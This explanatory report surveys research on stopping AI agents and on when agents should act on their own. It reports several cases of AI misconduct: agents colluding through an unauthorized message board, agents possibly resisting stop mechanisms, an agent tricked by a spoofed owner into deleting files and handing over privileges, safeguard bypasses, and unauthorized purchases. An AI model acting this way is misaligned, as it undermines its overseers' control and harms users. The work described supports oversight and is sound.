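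It also recommends testing agents together if they will work together. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were meant to work separately but communicated through an unauthorized message board, so testing each agent alone would not have shown what they could do as a group. In a drill for the travel assistant, the tester would start the hotel agent and schedule the midnight check before anyone gave the order to stop. The tester would then look at the airline's and the hotel's records, as well as the assistant's own, and look again after midnight.

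An agent could stop completely in a drill and still leave the user without a ticket. Testers would therefore learn more by ordering the stop at several points in the rebooking, including after the agent sends the payment but before the airline responds. They could also check that a person can finish the job from the checkpoint. Even then, a drill shows only how the stop worked under the conditions tested. An agent that complies during an announced exercise might look for a way around a stop that prevents it from finishing real work, so a good drill tests whether the agent has lost access instead of relying on its reply.

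### Who may press the button

Perez argues that the phrase "kill switch" draws attention to the device and away from the people who have to use it. A working stop also requires someone with the authority to order it, evidence that justifies the order, and agreement about whose knowledge counts. He compares four kinds of stop.

| Kind of stop | Example | Who may order it | What justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
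| Simple | Escalator | Anyone present | A danger that people can see |
| Sequenced | Chemical plant | Trained operators, regulators and courts | Limits that standards and licences set in advance |
| Networked | Railway | Passengers raise an alarm; drivers and controllers assess it and can also act themselves | Signals that a rulebook defines for each role |
| Distributed | AI agent | The developer, the deployer and the infrastructure operator, each for one part | Largely the company's own judgement, based on evidence that the agent may have altered |

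Even a simple stop can fail because nobody uses it. In February 2026, an escalator at a station near Boston trapped a man by his clothing, and passengers walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding people about the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a woman that July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Two accidents can't show that the campaign made the difference. Trained people also fail to act. Perez cites a Flight Safety Foundation report by Blajev and Curtis (2017), which found that pilots abandon only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require them to abandon such an approach.

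The person who sees the danger may also lack permission to stop it. After a 2012 refinery fire, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and the qualified operator in charge order one. With agents, the gap between seeing a danger and being able to stop it can be wider. In Perez's example, an agent lets an oven overheat while the only person in the kitchen is a child who has no account and doesn't understand the system. An ordinary off switch on the oven would solve that problem, whatever the agent was doing.

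If anyone can stop an agent, though, strangers can stop it too. Perez describes a case from Shapira and colleagues' *Agents of Chaos* (2026) in which a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner. On his instructions, the agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges. The deletion and the handover did more lasting damage than the halt. This suggests that many people could safely be allowed to pause an agent, provided only a verified owner can delete its work, change its permissions or start it again. Pausing can also do harm, since a prankster could time the pause to fall between two tickets.

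OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes another way to divide the authority. For a model that works on long tasks, the company built a monitor that looks for signs that the model is getting around a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. A false alarm then delays the task instead of ending it. This works when the danger is to the user's own files, but a user who wants the job finished may be a poor judge of a danger to somebody else.

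The monitor checks the whole session because an agent can go wrong through a series of steps that each look reasonable. Perez calls this drift and cites Dhodapkar and Pishori's *SafetyDrift* (2026), in which a simple monitor detected about 95% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. That could leave time to stop an agent before the harm, but with Control Room's maximum delay, only if each step took about ten seconds or longer.

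According to Perez, the main difference between agents and older machines is that a capable agent may work against the stop mechanism, whereas a train resists braking only through its momentum. He acknowledges that nobody knows how often agents do this in real use.

Companies and governments can also disagree about who has final authority over a stop. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government pointed to a method of bypassing the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. It restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July, after training a classifier to block the method.

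Perez notes that the technical means to cut off access existed throughout, though the two sides disagreed about everything else. The case also shows how blunt a stop at the model level can be. The stop applied to people the order didn't cover, and any agent that depended on one of the models would have had to switch to another model or halt partway through its task.

### How often harmful systems were stopped

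Perez collected about 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI, and analyzed 1,213 of them. No stop occurred in roughly 80% of the analyzed cases.

When a stop was possible but didn't happen, the obstacle depended on the kind of harm. With deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, someone could usually intervene in practice, but nobody had clear authority to do so. With vehicles, robots and other systems that acted physically or autonomously, the technical means to stop them were mostly missing. A better switch alone would therefore do little about harms like deepfakes and fraud, and vehicles and robots would need more than a law naming a responsible official.

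Perez also found that stops became more likely as systems became more autonomous, though he treats this as an early indication. This is compatible with the finding that autonomous systems often lacked the means to be stopped, because that finding concerns only the cases without a stop. A robot that injures someone may also attract attention faster than a biased score does, and its operator is easier to identify.

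These figures depend on how two language models from different laboratories read the cases. The models coded the incidents independently, following a protocol that Perez fixed in advance. This protects against the quirks of one model and against changing the categories to suit the results. But both could misread the same report, or record "no stop" because the report didn't mention one.

The choice of cases also affects the 80% figure. An incident database records harm, so it probably misses cases in which someone stopped a system before it did any, which would make stops look rarer than they are. The database also covers many kinds of AI, from image generators to cars, so the figure doesn't estimate how often people fail to stop language-model agents. It is better evidence that responses to reported harm often don't include a stop than that attempted stops fail.

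### What the law requires

Perez then examined forty governance instruments, including laws and voluntary frameworks, from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping. None fully specifies how the people involved should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when the system may run again.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the person overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The provider has to build this capability, and the organization deploying the system has to make sure oversight takes place. Under Article 26, deployers must also suspend use when they have reason to think the system presents certain risks. The Act doesn't specify who within these organizations may order a halt, what evidence they need,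 or how to decide when to resume.

These duties don't apply yet. A change to the Act that took effect in July 2026 delayed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties also won't cover every agent. The Act classifies systems as high-risk by their use, such as screening job applicants, so an assistant that books flights would probably fall outside Article 14, even though it needs a safe state as much as many systems it covers.

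South Korean law provides for the emergency shutdown of intelligent information services, but only at the request of a government agency. Perez found no AI-specific instrument in the United States that gives anyone the power to halt a running system. The June order to Anthropic relied on export controls, which restrict what foreigners can obtain. They are an awkward basis for stopping a dangerous system, since Americans could have kept using the models if Anthropic had been able to tell them from foreign users.

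Perez also found that no leading AI developer's safety framework provided for halting a model already in operation. About a month after this version of his paper, OpenAI announced Control Room, a dedicated system for stopping its research models. But OpenAI chose to build it and decides when to use it, and the system gives no outside authority a way to order a stop.

Perez's proposed reforms would require companies to maintain the ability to stop an agentic system at every point where someone could halt it. A public authority would have emergency power over the infrastructure, such as the computing services on which agents run, and regulators and independent evaluators would have an enforceable right to the evidence. He would also require preparations for failed stops, including backup channels and ways to repair the harm. A public power to cut off computing would be useful if a developer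 couldn't or wouldn't act, but it could also interrupt hospitals or payment systems that share the same infrastructure. Perez accepts that a stop regime has to consider the risks of stopping too much and too little.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, is narrower. IT Brew reports that it would require companies that build the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to shut those systems down. A Senate bill announced in September also proposes an emergency button. Congress had passed no law of this kind by early October, when Perez finished his paper. The Indian Express reports that California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered an expert panel in September to consider a kill switch for advanced systems.

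A duty to maintain the ability to stop a system would help where that ability is missing. It wouldn't have settled OpenAI's September case, in which staff could shut the run down by hand but didn't know whether they should.

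## When does an unprompted action count as initiative?

An agent that stops whenever its user tells it to can still waste the user's time. If a travel assistant sends twenty messages a day that nobody asked for, the user can easily switch it off, but may not know whether they would lose anything useful. Some of the messages may have saved a trip, or the user may have already known everything in them. To find out, we have to judge whether the agent really chose to step in and whether the user was better off because it did.

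### What makes a step proactive

Tang and colleagues call a step proactive if it meets four conditions:

- the agent introduces something that the user's request or a preset rule hadn't already settled, such as the moment to speak, a new subgoal, a question or a purchase;
- it could have stayed silent or done something else;
- it chose the step because of what it believes about the user's goal, the situation and the likely consequences;
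- it aims at a benefit that the user would endorse or that serves a shared task.

Like the flight check-in reminder mentioned earlier, an alarm set for seven o'clock leaves nothing to decide, so it fails the first three conditions. It can't skip ringing, and it has no beliefs about whether the user is already awake. An assistant would meet all four conditions if it noticed overnight that the user's train now left earlier and decided to wake them at half past six, when it could have left the alarm at seven.

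The conditions also apply to work the user requested. If the user asks for a flight to Lisbon, choosing which websites to search isn't proactive, because it is part of the job. Pointing out that the user's passport expires before the return date is proactive, because the request didn't require checking the passport. A clarifying question can also be proactive if the agent could have proceeded on an assumption instead. If the harness requires the agent to ask before every purchase, asking isn't proactive, because the agent didn't choose to do it.

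A step can be valuable without meeting these conditions. If a hospital's protocol requires a monitoring agent to alert a nurse, the agent can't choose to stay silent, so the alert isn't proactive even if it saves a life. A step can also meet all four conditions and help nobody, because they concern the agent's aims, not its results. Even a well-timed message can fail them. An airline's app might learn when each customer is most likely to buy an upgrade, but it isn't providing a proactive service if it aims only at sales.

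Earlier work on robots put more weight on prediction. *On Proactive Human–AI Systems* (Grosinger, 2022) defined proactivity as starting anticipatory action based on reasoning, and classed fixed rules that respond to an outside trigger as reactive. Oh and colleagues also define proactivity as anticipatory behaviour. The definitions hardly differ for a cancelled flight, because even though the cancellation has already happened, an assistant deciding whether to mention it still has to predict whether the user will find out in time.

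### Three levels and four checks

Bui and Evangelopoulos's three levels for coding agents differ both in what starts the agent and in what happens after the developer responds.

| Level | What starts the agent | Can it decide not to speak? | What the developer's response changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | A prompt from the developer | It runs only when prompted | The current task |
| Scheduled | A schedule or a preset event | It may filter or rank results, but doesn't learn when to interrupt | That piece of work |
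| Situation-Aware | Its own continuous monitoring of events | Yes, at every decision | When and how it speaks in future |

For example, a Scheduled agent might report outdated software components every morning, even after the developer has dismissed the report thirty times. A Situation-Aware agent would learn to hold minor warnings until the developer finished concentrating on other work, but would still raise urgent ones right away.

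Bui and Evangelopoulos also propose four checks on an unprompted contribution. It should be relevant now, so its expected benefit should outweigh the disruption to the developer and it shouldn't be able to wait safely. It should be grounded, so that a reviewer can find the files, tickets or messages that support it. Its form should match the need. The agent should notify the developer of something they should know, ask a question when what the developer wants is unclear, draft work that is routine and unambiguous, and stay silent about anything of low value. Finally, the agent should be able to learn from the contribution, so that a dismissal or an edit affects what it does next time.

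In one example, a payment company announces that it will retire an old version of its interface in two weeks. The developer is dealing with an unrelated emergency and no tests are failing, so the agent should stay silent. The same announcement becomes more relevant later, when the developer starts changing the checkout code, automated tests begin to show warnings about the old interface, and a team chat confirms that the migration will happen this week. The agent should now notify the developer and cite this evidence. If the developer then hands over the routine part of the migration, the agent should draft the changes.

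Few products seem to work this way. Bui and Evangelopoulos compared the public documentation of five deployed coding agents in May 2026 and found that none of it described a meaningful interruption cost or an explicit choice to stay silent. They rated Cursor's Background Agents as Reactive and the other four (GitHub Copilot's coding agent, Google's Jules, Cursor Automations and Claude Code's routines) as Scheduled. Only Cursor Automations showed even partial evidence of learning from developers' responses, because it has a memory feature. They placed only LangChain's Ambient Agents, a reference design rather than a deployed product, at the Situation-Aware level.

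The audit shows only what companies document, and a company may estimate how disruptive an interruption would be without publishing that it does. Bui and Evangelopoulos also work at Google, which makes one of the products they rated. They found some of the missing features in products outside software development, which suggests that coding agents could adopt them without inventing anything new.

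### Comparing the outcome with silence

Whether a step helped depends on what would have happened without it. The main criterion for initiative is therefore a subtraction:

value of a step = outcome with the step − outcome under silence − added costs

Tang and colleagues apply this comparison to an agent's overall behavior, averaged over users and situations. The downsides include the burden on the user, the loss of privacy and the risk of harm. An evaluator has to decide how to weight each one before seeing the results, since otherwise they could choose weights that make almost any agent look worthwhile.

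Suppose an agent learns at two in the morning that the airline has cancelled the user's flight that evening. If the agent stays silent, the user may still get a text from the airline, check the flight, or hear from the agent later. If plenty of seats remain on other flights, waking the user brings no better result than telling them at breakfast and interrupts their sleep, so the message has negative value even though it is true and relevant.

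A notification can improve the outcome only through what the user does after reading it. Suppose the airline really has cancelled a flight, and a user who misses the news would lose 60 minutes. Suppose also that users would overlook the airline's own email 25% of the time, that they would read the assistant's message in time in 80% of those cases, and that half of those who read it could do something useful. The message would then prevent the loss in 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 10%, of real cancellations. That saves an average of 6 minutes, and the message takes 2 minutes to read, so the user gains 4 minutes on average.

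The calculation changes if some of the alerts are false. A false alert takes just as long to read but can't save any time.

| Share of alerts that are real | Average time saved per alert | Time to read it | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6 minutes | 2 minutes | 4 minutes |
| One in two | 3 minutes | 2 minutes | 1 minute |
| One in three | 2 minutes | 2 minutes | 0 minutes |
| One in five | 1.2 minutes | 2 minutes | −0.8 minutes |

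If only one alert in five is real, the user loses an average of 0.8 minutes per alert, even though some save an hour. This assumes that a false alert wastes only the time spent reading it. The harm could be greater if the user believed a false alert and, for example, cancelled a hotel room they needed.

Two minutes may also be too low. Bui and Evangelopoulos cite research in which developers needed 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an on-screen interruption while fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes while working on architecture or security. At 10 minutes per interruption, the user would lose 4 minutes on the average alert even if every alert were real. So the same message could be worth sending at breakfast but not during a bug fix. Bui and Evangelopoulos caution that these recovery times may not apply to messages that people can open when they like.

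An agent can also make a notification more useful by preparing what the user needs next. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that receives a late-night notice that the user's flight the next morning has been cancelled. Before asking for the user's attention, it works out what else is affected, such as a meeting or hotel reservation, and whether to rebook or take the train. It then presents a recovery plan, but leaves bookings, payments and messages for the user to confirm. If a plan like this raised the share of users who could act usefully from a half to three-quarters, a real alert would save an average of 9 minutes. Even if the plan took 3 minutes to read, the user would gain 6.

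The value of a question also depends on a later decision. Tang and colleagues show that a question provides no useful information if the answer wouldn't change the agent's beliefs, its permissions or the value of anything it might do next. For example, if the assistant would hold a seat whatever the user replied, it gains nothing by first asking whether the trip is still on.

### Why speaking can be initiative and acting may not be

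Researchers have often arranged unprompted behaviour on a scale from speaking to acting. *Improving Proactive Dialog Agents Using Socially-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses four steps, ranging from not intrusive to very intrusive: None, Notification, Suggestion and Intervention. At Intervention, the agent makes the user's choice for them. *ProactEgoMem* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that watch video from the user's point of view, has a notification level and a more advanced intervention level. These scales describe how much the agent takes over, but readers can easily mistake them for rankings of how much it helps.

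One of the benchmark's examples shows why that would be a mistake. At the intervention level, an assistant notices that the user has turned on a tap and an oven, tracks both in the background, and reports when the user has turned them off. A user who has just turned off the oven doesn't need to be told. Warning the user on their way out of the house that the oven is still on would require less of the agent and could prevent a fire.

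Travel offers similar cases. The figures below keep the 60-minute loss and assume that the user has given the assistant permission to rebook.

| What the assistant does | What would have happened under silence | Time saved | Added cost | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns the user | The user would have gone to the airport for nothing | 60 minutes | 2 minutes to read the message | 58 minutes |
| Warns the user | The user had already rebooked | None | 2 minutes to read the message | −2 minutes |
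| Rebooks | The last seat would have gone overnight | 60 minutes | 5 minutes to check the booking | 55 minutes |
| Rebooks | The user would have taken the train | None | 30 minutes to claim a refund | −30 minutes |

The timely warning counts as initiative and the unneeded rebooking doesn't, even though the assistant did far more in rebooking than in sending a message. An unwanted action is usually harder to put right than an unwanted message. That is a reason to be more careful before acting, but it doesn't make a successful action more valuable than a warning with the same result.

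In one of Grosinger's examples, a robot sees its owner packing for a hike and could fetch the backpack. If it also knows that a thunderstorm is likely at the destination, it may do better to warn the owner instead. In another example, a phone is ringing, and the robot can bring it over or mention the missed call later. The better choice depends on whether the owner is busy. *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which experts judged agents' unprompted help, makes the same point about its four levels of action: "Higher levels do not imply better assistance."

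Research on conversation had already distinguished leading the conversation from leading the task. In *Tracking Initiative in Collaborative Dialogue Interactions* (1997), Chu-Carroll and Brown described a student who wants to take a course and asks who teaches it. An adviser might reply that the student can't take it without completing an earlier course. That reply takes what they call the dialogue initiative, because it changes the subject to a problem with the plan. An adviser who also recommends a different course takes the task initiative too, by proposing what the student should do.

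In both replies the adviser only talks, so even this older distinction doesn't separate speaking from acting. It also doesn't settle which reply helps more. The recommendation is useful to a student who doesn't know the alternatives, but otherwise the correction is enough. In recorded conversations about moving goods by train, Chu-Carroll and Brown found that one speaker led the task while the other led the talk in about a quarter of turns. Annotators agreed less often about who led the task than about who led the talk.

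### When nobody can see what silence would have brought

The most obvious difficulty with the criterion is that it compares two outcomes, and only one of them can be observed. If the agent warns the user and the user rebooks a flight, nobody can know whether the user would have rebooked anyway, perhaps after reading the airline's email five minutes later. When the agent stays silent, it learns even less, because it often can't tell whether the user needed help.

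Acceptance is easier to observe. *PRISM* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an agent step in when the user is likely enough to accept its help, with a threshold that depends on how harmful missed help and false alarms would be. Developers can check this prediction against what users do. But a user may accept a warning about a flight cancellation they already know about, or dismiss a warning because they are busy and then miss their flight. Tang and colleagues add that an agent rewarded for acceptance will favour moments when people accept easily, and may overlook people who would benefit more.

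Researchers can test software by running the same task with and without a step. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) did this with a second model, called a critic, that interrupted an agent when it predicted the agent would fail. Given one run that would fail and one that would succeed, the critic rated the failing run as riskier about 94% of the time. Yet in one test its interruptions reduced an agent's success rate on question-answering tasks from 64% to 38%. They rescued some runs that would have failed but derailed more that would have succeeded.

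Vasudev and colleagues express the change in the success rate as

p × r − (1 − p) × d,

where p is the share of runs that would fail without the critic, r is the share of those that it rescues, and d is the share of successful runs that it disrupts. In a pilot with simulated household tasks, one agent failed about 89% of the time, and the critic rescued about 12% of failing runs and disrupted about 56% of successful ones. This gives a gain of roughly 4.5 percentage points. If the agent had failed only half the time, the same critic would have lowered its success rate by 22 points.

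These rates come from agents in a simulator, so they don't measure how often a travel alert helps people. But the formula uses the same subtraction as the criterion, and it shows that an agent can correctly identify who needs help and still make things worse by stepping in. For human users, researchers have to estimate the outcome they didn't observe by comparing many similar moments in which an agent did and didn't speak. Without that comparison, a company can claim that users accepted its agent's suggestions, but not that the suggestions helped.

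### When the user's goal is not settled

An evaluator can't say that a step improved the outcome without knowing what the user wanted. Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026), in *Position: Knowing Isn't Understanding*, argue that people often don't know this themselves, and that most work on proactive agents assumes they do. An agent may predict the user's next need well or choose a good moment to interrupt, but it does so within a fixed idea of the task. They looked for systems that deal with "unknown unknowns", meaning gaps nobody has recognized yet, and found even partial progress in only one family, which clarifies goals in dialogue with the user.

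For example, a user might ask for the earliest flight to a conference, and the assistant might mention that speakers can give their talks by video. This doesn't get the user there sooner, but it may be more useful than any flight the assistant could find if the user hadn't considered staying home and is glad to.

An evaluator could judge the step by what the user wants afterwards, but the assistant has helped shape those wants. An assistant that talked its user out of every difficult trip might score well, because the user would come to agree that the trips weren't worth it. Asking the user again some weeks later would help a little, since they would know more about what they had missed.

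Kaur and colleagues would instead ask whether the agent understood enough to justify how far it went. They call how far an agent goes its commitment, which is greater when a step has larger consequences or is harder to reverse. An agent that is unsure what the user is trying to achieve may mention an alternative or ask a question, but it shouldn't cancel the flight. Kaur and colleagues want evaluators to judge whether a step was warranted when the agent took it, not only whether it turned out well.

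Evaluators can handle part of this by applying the criterion to the average result of acting on the same evidence. Suppose the assistant rebooks a flight because of a rumour about a strike, and the strike happens. With the figures from the table, the rebooking was worth 55 minutes. But if nine such rumours in ten are false and each unneeded rebooking wastes 30 minutes, the assistant loses an average of 21.5 minutes per rebooking. It was lucky this time, so an evaluator shouldn't count the step as good judgement.

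Averaging doesn't supply a goal when the user has none. Kaur and colleagues also list as an open question how to measure whether an agent understands enough. Until someone can measure that, their advice to prefer reversible steps is useful mainly because it lets the user decide later what they want.

### When a helpful step was not allowed

An assistant might buy a replacement ticket without permission, get the last seat, and delight its user. The purchase would be valuable by the criterion but still unauthorized. Tang and colleagues don't count a lack of permission as a cost, because a large enough benefit could then outweigh it. A user who would welcome such purchases can authorize them in advance, perhaps up to a certain price.

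Even permission to send a message can be narrow. In one case from *HALO*, the agent's instructions allowed it to send a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". One model sent exactly that, and the human judge accepted it. Another model read the same restriction but added a name, a place and a request for Saturday morning. These details might have helped the recipient, but the judge rejected the message as excessive.

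Overstepping can also do harm that doesn't appear in the task's result. In a study with 30 people, Oh and colleagues found that trust fell sharply after an agent went further than the person wanted, or not far enough, even when it did the work correctly. An evaluator who checked only whether the assistant got the right seat would miss this loss of trust.

Organizations have long faced the same problem with employees. Kaur and colleagues describe a model from organizational research in which each job has a core of fixed duties, a surrounding zone where initiative is welcome because mistakes can be corrected, and an outer limit beyond which initiative becomes overreach. Employees learn this limit from shared norms and their colleagues' reactions. Agents mostly lack those signals, so users and developers have to set the limits explicitly.

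## How should an agent choose between silence, a question, a notification and an action?

An agent has to choose while it is still unsure whether the user needs help, unlike an evaluator, who can later compare what the agent did with what would probably have happened if it had stayed silent. The agent therefore has to consider what each option would be worth if the user needs help and if they don't. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) showed how software can make this choice by comparing expected utilities.

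His example was LookOut, a program that examined each email a user opened and could bring up their calendar with an appointment already filled in. A text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Based on that estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or went ahead.

Suppose the only choice is between going ahead and doing nothing. Going ahead brings a benefit b if the user wants an appointment and a harm h if they don't, both measured against doing nothing. If p is the probability that they want one, going ahead is worth pb − (1 − p)h on average. This is positive when p is greater than

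p* = h / (h + b).

If a wanted appointment brings 3 units of benefit and an unwanted one does 1 unit of harm, the threshold p* is 0.25. An unwanted appointment does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the threshold rises. It falls when the user is in a hurry and would lose more by going without help.

A question usually does less harm than an unwanted action but less good than a wanted one, because the user has to answer before anything happens. LookOut therefore set two thresholds for the probability that the user wanted it to act. It did nothing below the lower threshold, asked between the two, and acted above the higher one. Users could change the utilities or set the thresholds directly. Horvitz points out that a threshold chosen by hand still implies utilities. Someone who wants software to act when there is a 25% chance that the action is wanted is assuming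 that an unwanted action does a third as much harm as a wanted one does good.

LookOut also took more limited action when it had less information. If it couldn't determine the date and time of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely day, week or month and left the rest to the user.

### Alerts that can wait

Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, applied the same reasoning to email. People check their mail eventually, so an alert is useful only if they read the message sooner because of it. Its net value is

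(time saved) × (expected loss per hour of delay) − (expected cost of interrupting).

The system uses the message to estimate the loss, and it uses signs of what the user is doing, such as their calendar, typing and office sounds, to estimate how disruptive an interruption would be.

Suppose an email has a 20% chance of being urgent. The user loses 10 points for every hour an urgent email goes unread and 0.5 for any other email, so the expected loss is 2.4 points an hour. If the user would check their mail in two hours anyway, an alert now saves 4.8 points. There is a 70% chance that the user is concentrating and would lose 8 points from the interruption, and a 30% chance that they are browsing and would lose 1. The expected loss from interrupting is 5.9 points, so the agent should wait. If the user wouldn't check for three hours, an alert would save 7.2 points, and the agent should send it.

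Two such emails in one alert would save 9.6 points, which could justify an interruption that neither email justifies alone. But Horvitz and colleagues warn that adding up the values may exaggerate the benefit, because emails that arrive in sequence often concern the same thing. If an airline sends three messages about one cancellation, for example, adding their values would count much of the same benefit three times.

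An agent that tests each alert separately can also interrupt too often. In an example from *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, an assistant receives three things at about the same time: an urgent warning from the user's workplace, several messages from relatives about an event at the children's school, and a health alert that the user has been sitting still for hours. Each may be worth mentioning, but the warning should come first, the health alert can wait for a pause, and a summary of the school messages can come later. If the messages were about a child on the way to hospital, they would come first.

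Horvitz and colleagues later built a system that used the user's activity and calendar to estimate how disruptive taking a phone call would be. The survey *Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017) describes this work and recommends tailoring such estimates to each person, because some people don't mind interruptions at work and others find them very disruptive.

### Comparing the best permitted step with silence

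Tang and colleagues extend Horvitz's rule to agents that can use tools. At each opportunity, the agent finds the most valuable step it has permission to take, and takes it only if its value is greater than that of staying silent. Each value includes what the agent can expect to achieve afterwards, so the value of silence includes the chance to step in later.

A single decision is easier to start with, where silence means the assistant never returns to the matter. Suppose the airline has cancelled a flight, and p is the probability that the user needs help with it. The values below are illustrative points, measured relative to silence, and assume the user has authorized every option.

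| What the assistant does | Value if the user doesn't need help | Value if the user does | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Notifies the user | −2 | 6 | −2 + 8p |
| Holds a seat | −6 | 12 | −6 + 18p |
| Rebooks | −20 | 12 | −20 + 32p |

If we ignore the hold for now, notifying is better than silence when −2 + 8p is greater than 0, meaning p is above 0.25. Rebooking is better than notifying when −20 + 32p is greater than −2 + 8p, meaning p is above 0.75. Between those thresholds, the assistant should tell the user about the cancellation and leave the booking alone.

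If the assistant can also hold a seat, holding is better than notifying when p is above 0.40. In this example, holding is also better than rebooking unless p is 1, when the two are equal, because it helps a user who needs help just as much and does less harm to one who doesn't.

Now suppose the user is busy, so notifying them is worth 2 points less, or −4 + 8p. If the assistant can't hold a seat, it should start notifying at p = 0.50 instead of 0.25, and start rebooking at 0.67 instead of 0.75. It should therefore interrupt less readily and rebook more readily, assuming that rebooking doesn't disturb the user. If it can hold a seat without disturbing them, it should do that whenever p is above one third, and notifying is never the best choice.

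Tang and colleagues give the general result behind these thresholds. Each option's average value is a straight line in p, and the best option is the one whose line is highest. As p rises, the choice moves towards options with steeper lines, which gain more value when the user needs help. Some options are never the best at any p, as was true of rebooking once the hold was available.

### What waiting is worth

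In the table, silence is worth 0 because the assistant gets no second chance. Suppose instead that it is two in the morning, p is 0.5, and in an hour the airline's website will show whether the user has already arranged another flight. Without the hold, notifying now is worth 2 points and rebooking now is worth −4. If the assistant waits, half the time it will find that the user needs help and rebook, which is worth 12 points, and otherwise it will do nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 6 points on average, but an agent that valued silence at 0 would notify the user now.

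Waiting can make help less valuable, since seats may sell out in the meantime. If the delay lowers the value of every form of help by d points, waiting is worth 0.5 × (12 − d), which is more than the 2 points from notifying at once as long as d is less than 8. If d is 4, waiting is worth 8p at other values of p, and rebooking at once is better only when p is above 0.83.

Waiting is useful when the agent expects to learn something that could change its choice, or when the user will soon be easier to interrupt. If neither is true and seats are selling, waiting only makes the agent's help less valuable.

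### What a question is worth

With a question, the agent pays for information by taking up the user's attention. Tang and colleagues calculate the value of that information as

(average value of the best choice after the answer) − (value of the best choice without it) − (cost of asking).

Suppose the assistant can ask whether the user needs another flight, the user answers correctly at once, and asking subtracts 4 points. If p is 0.6, the best choice without asking is to notify, which is worth 2.8 points. If the assistant asks, it rebooks when the answer is yes, for an average of 0.6 × 12, or 7.2 points, before the 4-point deduction. Asking is therefore better than notifying by 7.2 − 4 − 2.8, or 0.4 points, so the assistant should ask.

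In general, asking is worth 12p − 4 points. Without the hold, the assistant should stay silent when p is below 0.25, notify from 0.25 to 0.50, ask from 0.50 to 0.80, and rebook above 0.80. When p is close to 1, the answer will almost certainly be yes, so the assistant would lose 4 points by asking and learn very little.

This order doesn't always hold. If the penalty for asking were 3 points instead of 4, asking would be better than notifying whenever p is above 0.25, and the assistant would never just notify. Tang and colleagues therefore reject the idea that asking, assisting and acting form a natural scale. They also note that a question may have value apart from its answer, for example because asking is polite.

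### Why permission comes before the comparison

Everything so far assumed that the user had authorized the rebooking. Subtracting a fixed penalty from the value of any unauthorized purchase won't prevent one if enough is at stake. With a penalty of 10 points, rebooking is worth 2 points at most, less than the 6 from a useful notification, so the assistant doesn't buy the ticket. But suppose the flight is to a wedding, the last seat will go while the user sleeps, and getting it is worth 50 points. Rebooking is still worth 40 after the penalty, so the assistant buys the ticket without permission.

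Tang and colleagues instead remove unauthorized actions before the agent compares its options, though the agent can still ask for permission. If it is 90% sure that the user needs help but isn't allowed to buy a ticket, a question that could also authorize the purchase is worth 6.8 points, compared with 5.2 for a notification. The user has to grant permission explicitly. The answer "Yes, I still have to be there" would make the agent certain that the user needs help but wouldn't authorize it to spend anything.

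They also remove actions that carry too high a risk of severe harm, even if the user has authorized them. A developer might rule out any action with more than a 1% chance of losing the user $1,000 or more. The agent then couldn't buy a non-refundable $1,500 ticket if there were a 5% chance that the user no longer wanted to travel, however valuable the purchase was on average.

Tang and colleagues treat ordinary burdens, such as interruptions and questions, differently. They give each a budget and have the agent count a penalty against itself whenever it draws on that budget. If each interruption carried a penalty of 2 points, notifying about the flight would begin at 0.50, just as it does for a busy user. Something important enough can still justify an interruption despite the penalty, but it cannot justify an unauthorized purchase.

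Permission can also cover some steps and not others. Tang and colleagues distinguish reading, drafting, making reversible changes, communicating with outsiders and making irreversible commitments, and would limit each permission to a particular object, purpose and period. An assistant that is allowed to hold seats but not buy them could hold one overnight and ask in the morning whether to buy it.

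### How developers build the rule

An agent rarely has a table of values to consult, so a developer has to approximate one. The simplest way is to write thresholds or instructions by hand, such as "after 10 p.m., report only changes to tomorrow's flights". Such a rule takes little effort to write and is easy to check. But Tang and colleagues note that thresholds that suit one user often don't suit another, and that handwritten rules don't explicitly account for long-term effects.

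A developer can also train a model on labelled examples to predict whether the user needs help or what the agent should do. The predictions depend on what the labels measure. One dataset that Tang and colleagues describe uses the moments when people turned to a language model as the moments when they needed help. A user who hasn't heard about a cancellation won't ask a language model about it, so such labels would miss the case where an unprompted message is most useful.

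An agent with an explicit model of the user can estimate what would happen if it spoke now, in an hour, or not at all. It can then calculate the value of waiting, which it couldn't do by predicting only whether the user needs help now. The planning takes time, and errors in the user model carry over into the decision. *When Not to Help* (Steyvers and Mayer, 2025) compares three policies over a long period, but only in simulations that use its own simplified model of the user.

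Reinforcement learning can estimate long-term value from experience, without anyone specifying how users behave. But the agent can learn when to stay quiet only if silence is one of its choices during training. Many of the systems Tang and colleagues reviewed were trained on conversations where it was already the agent's turn to speak, so they learned what to say but not whether to speak. Similarly, the agent can learn from refusals and unauthorized actions only if its training includes them.

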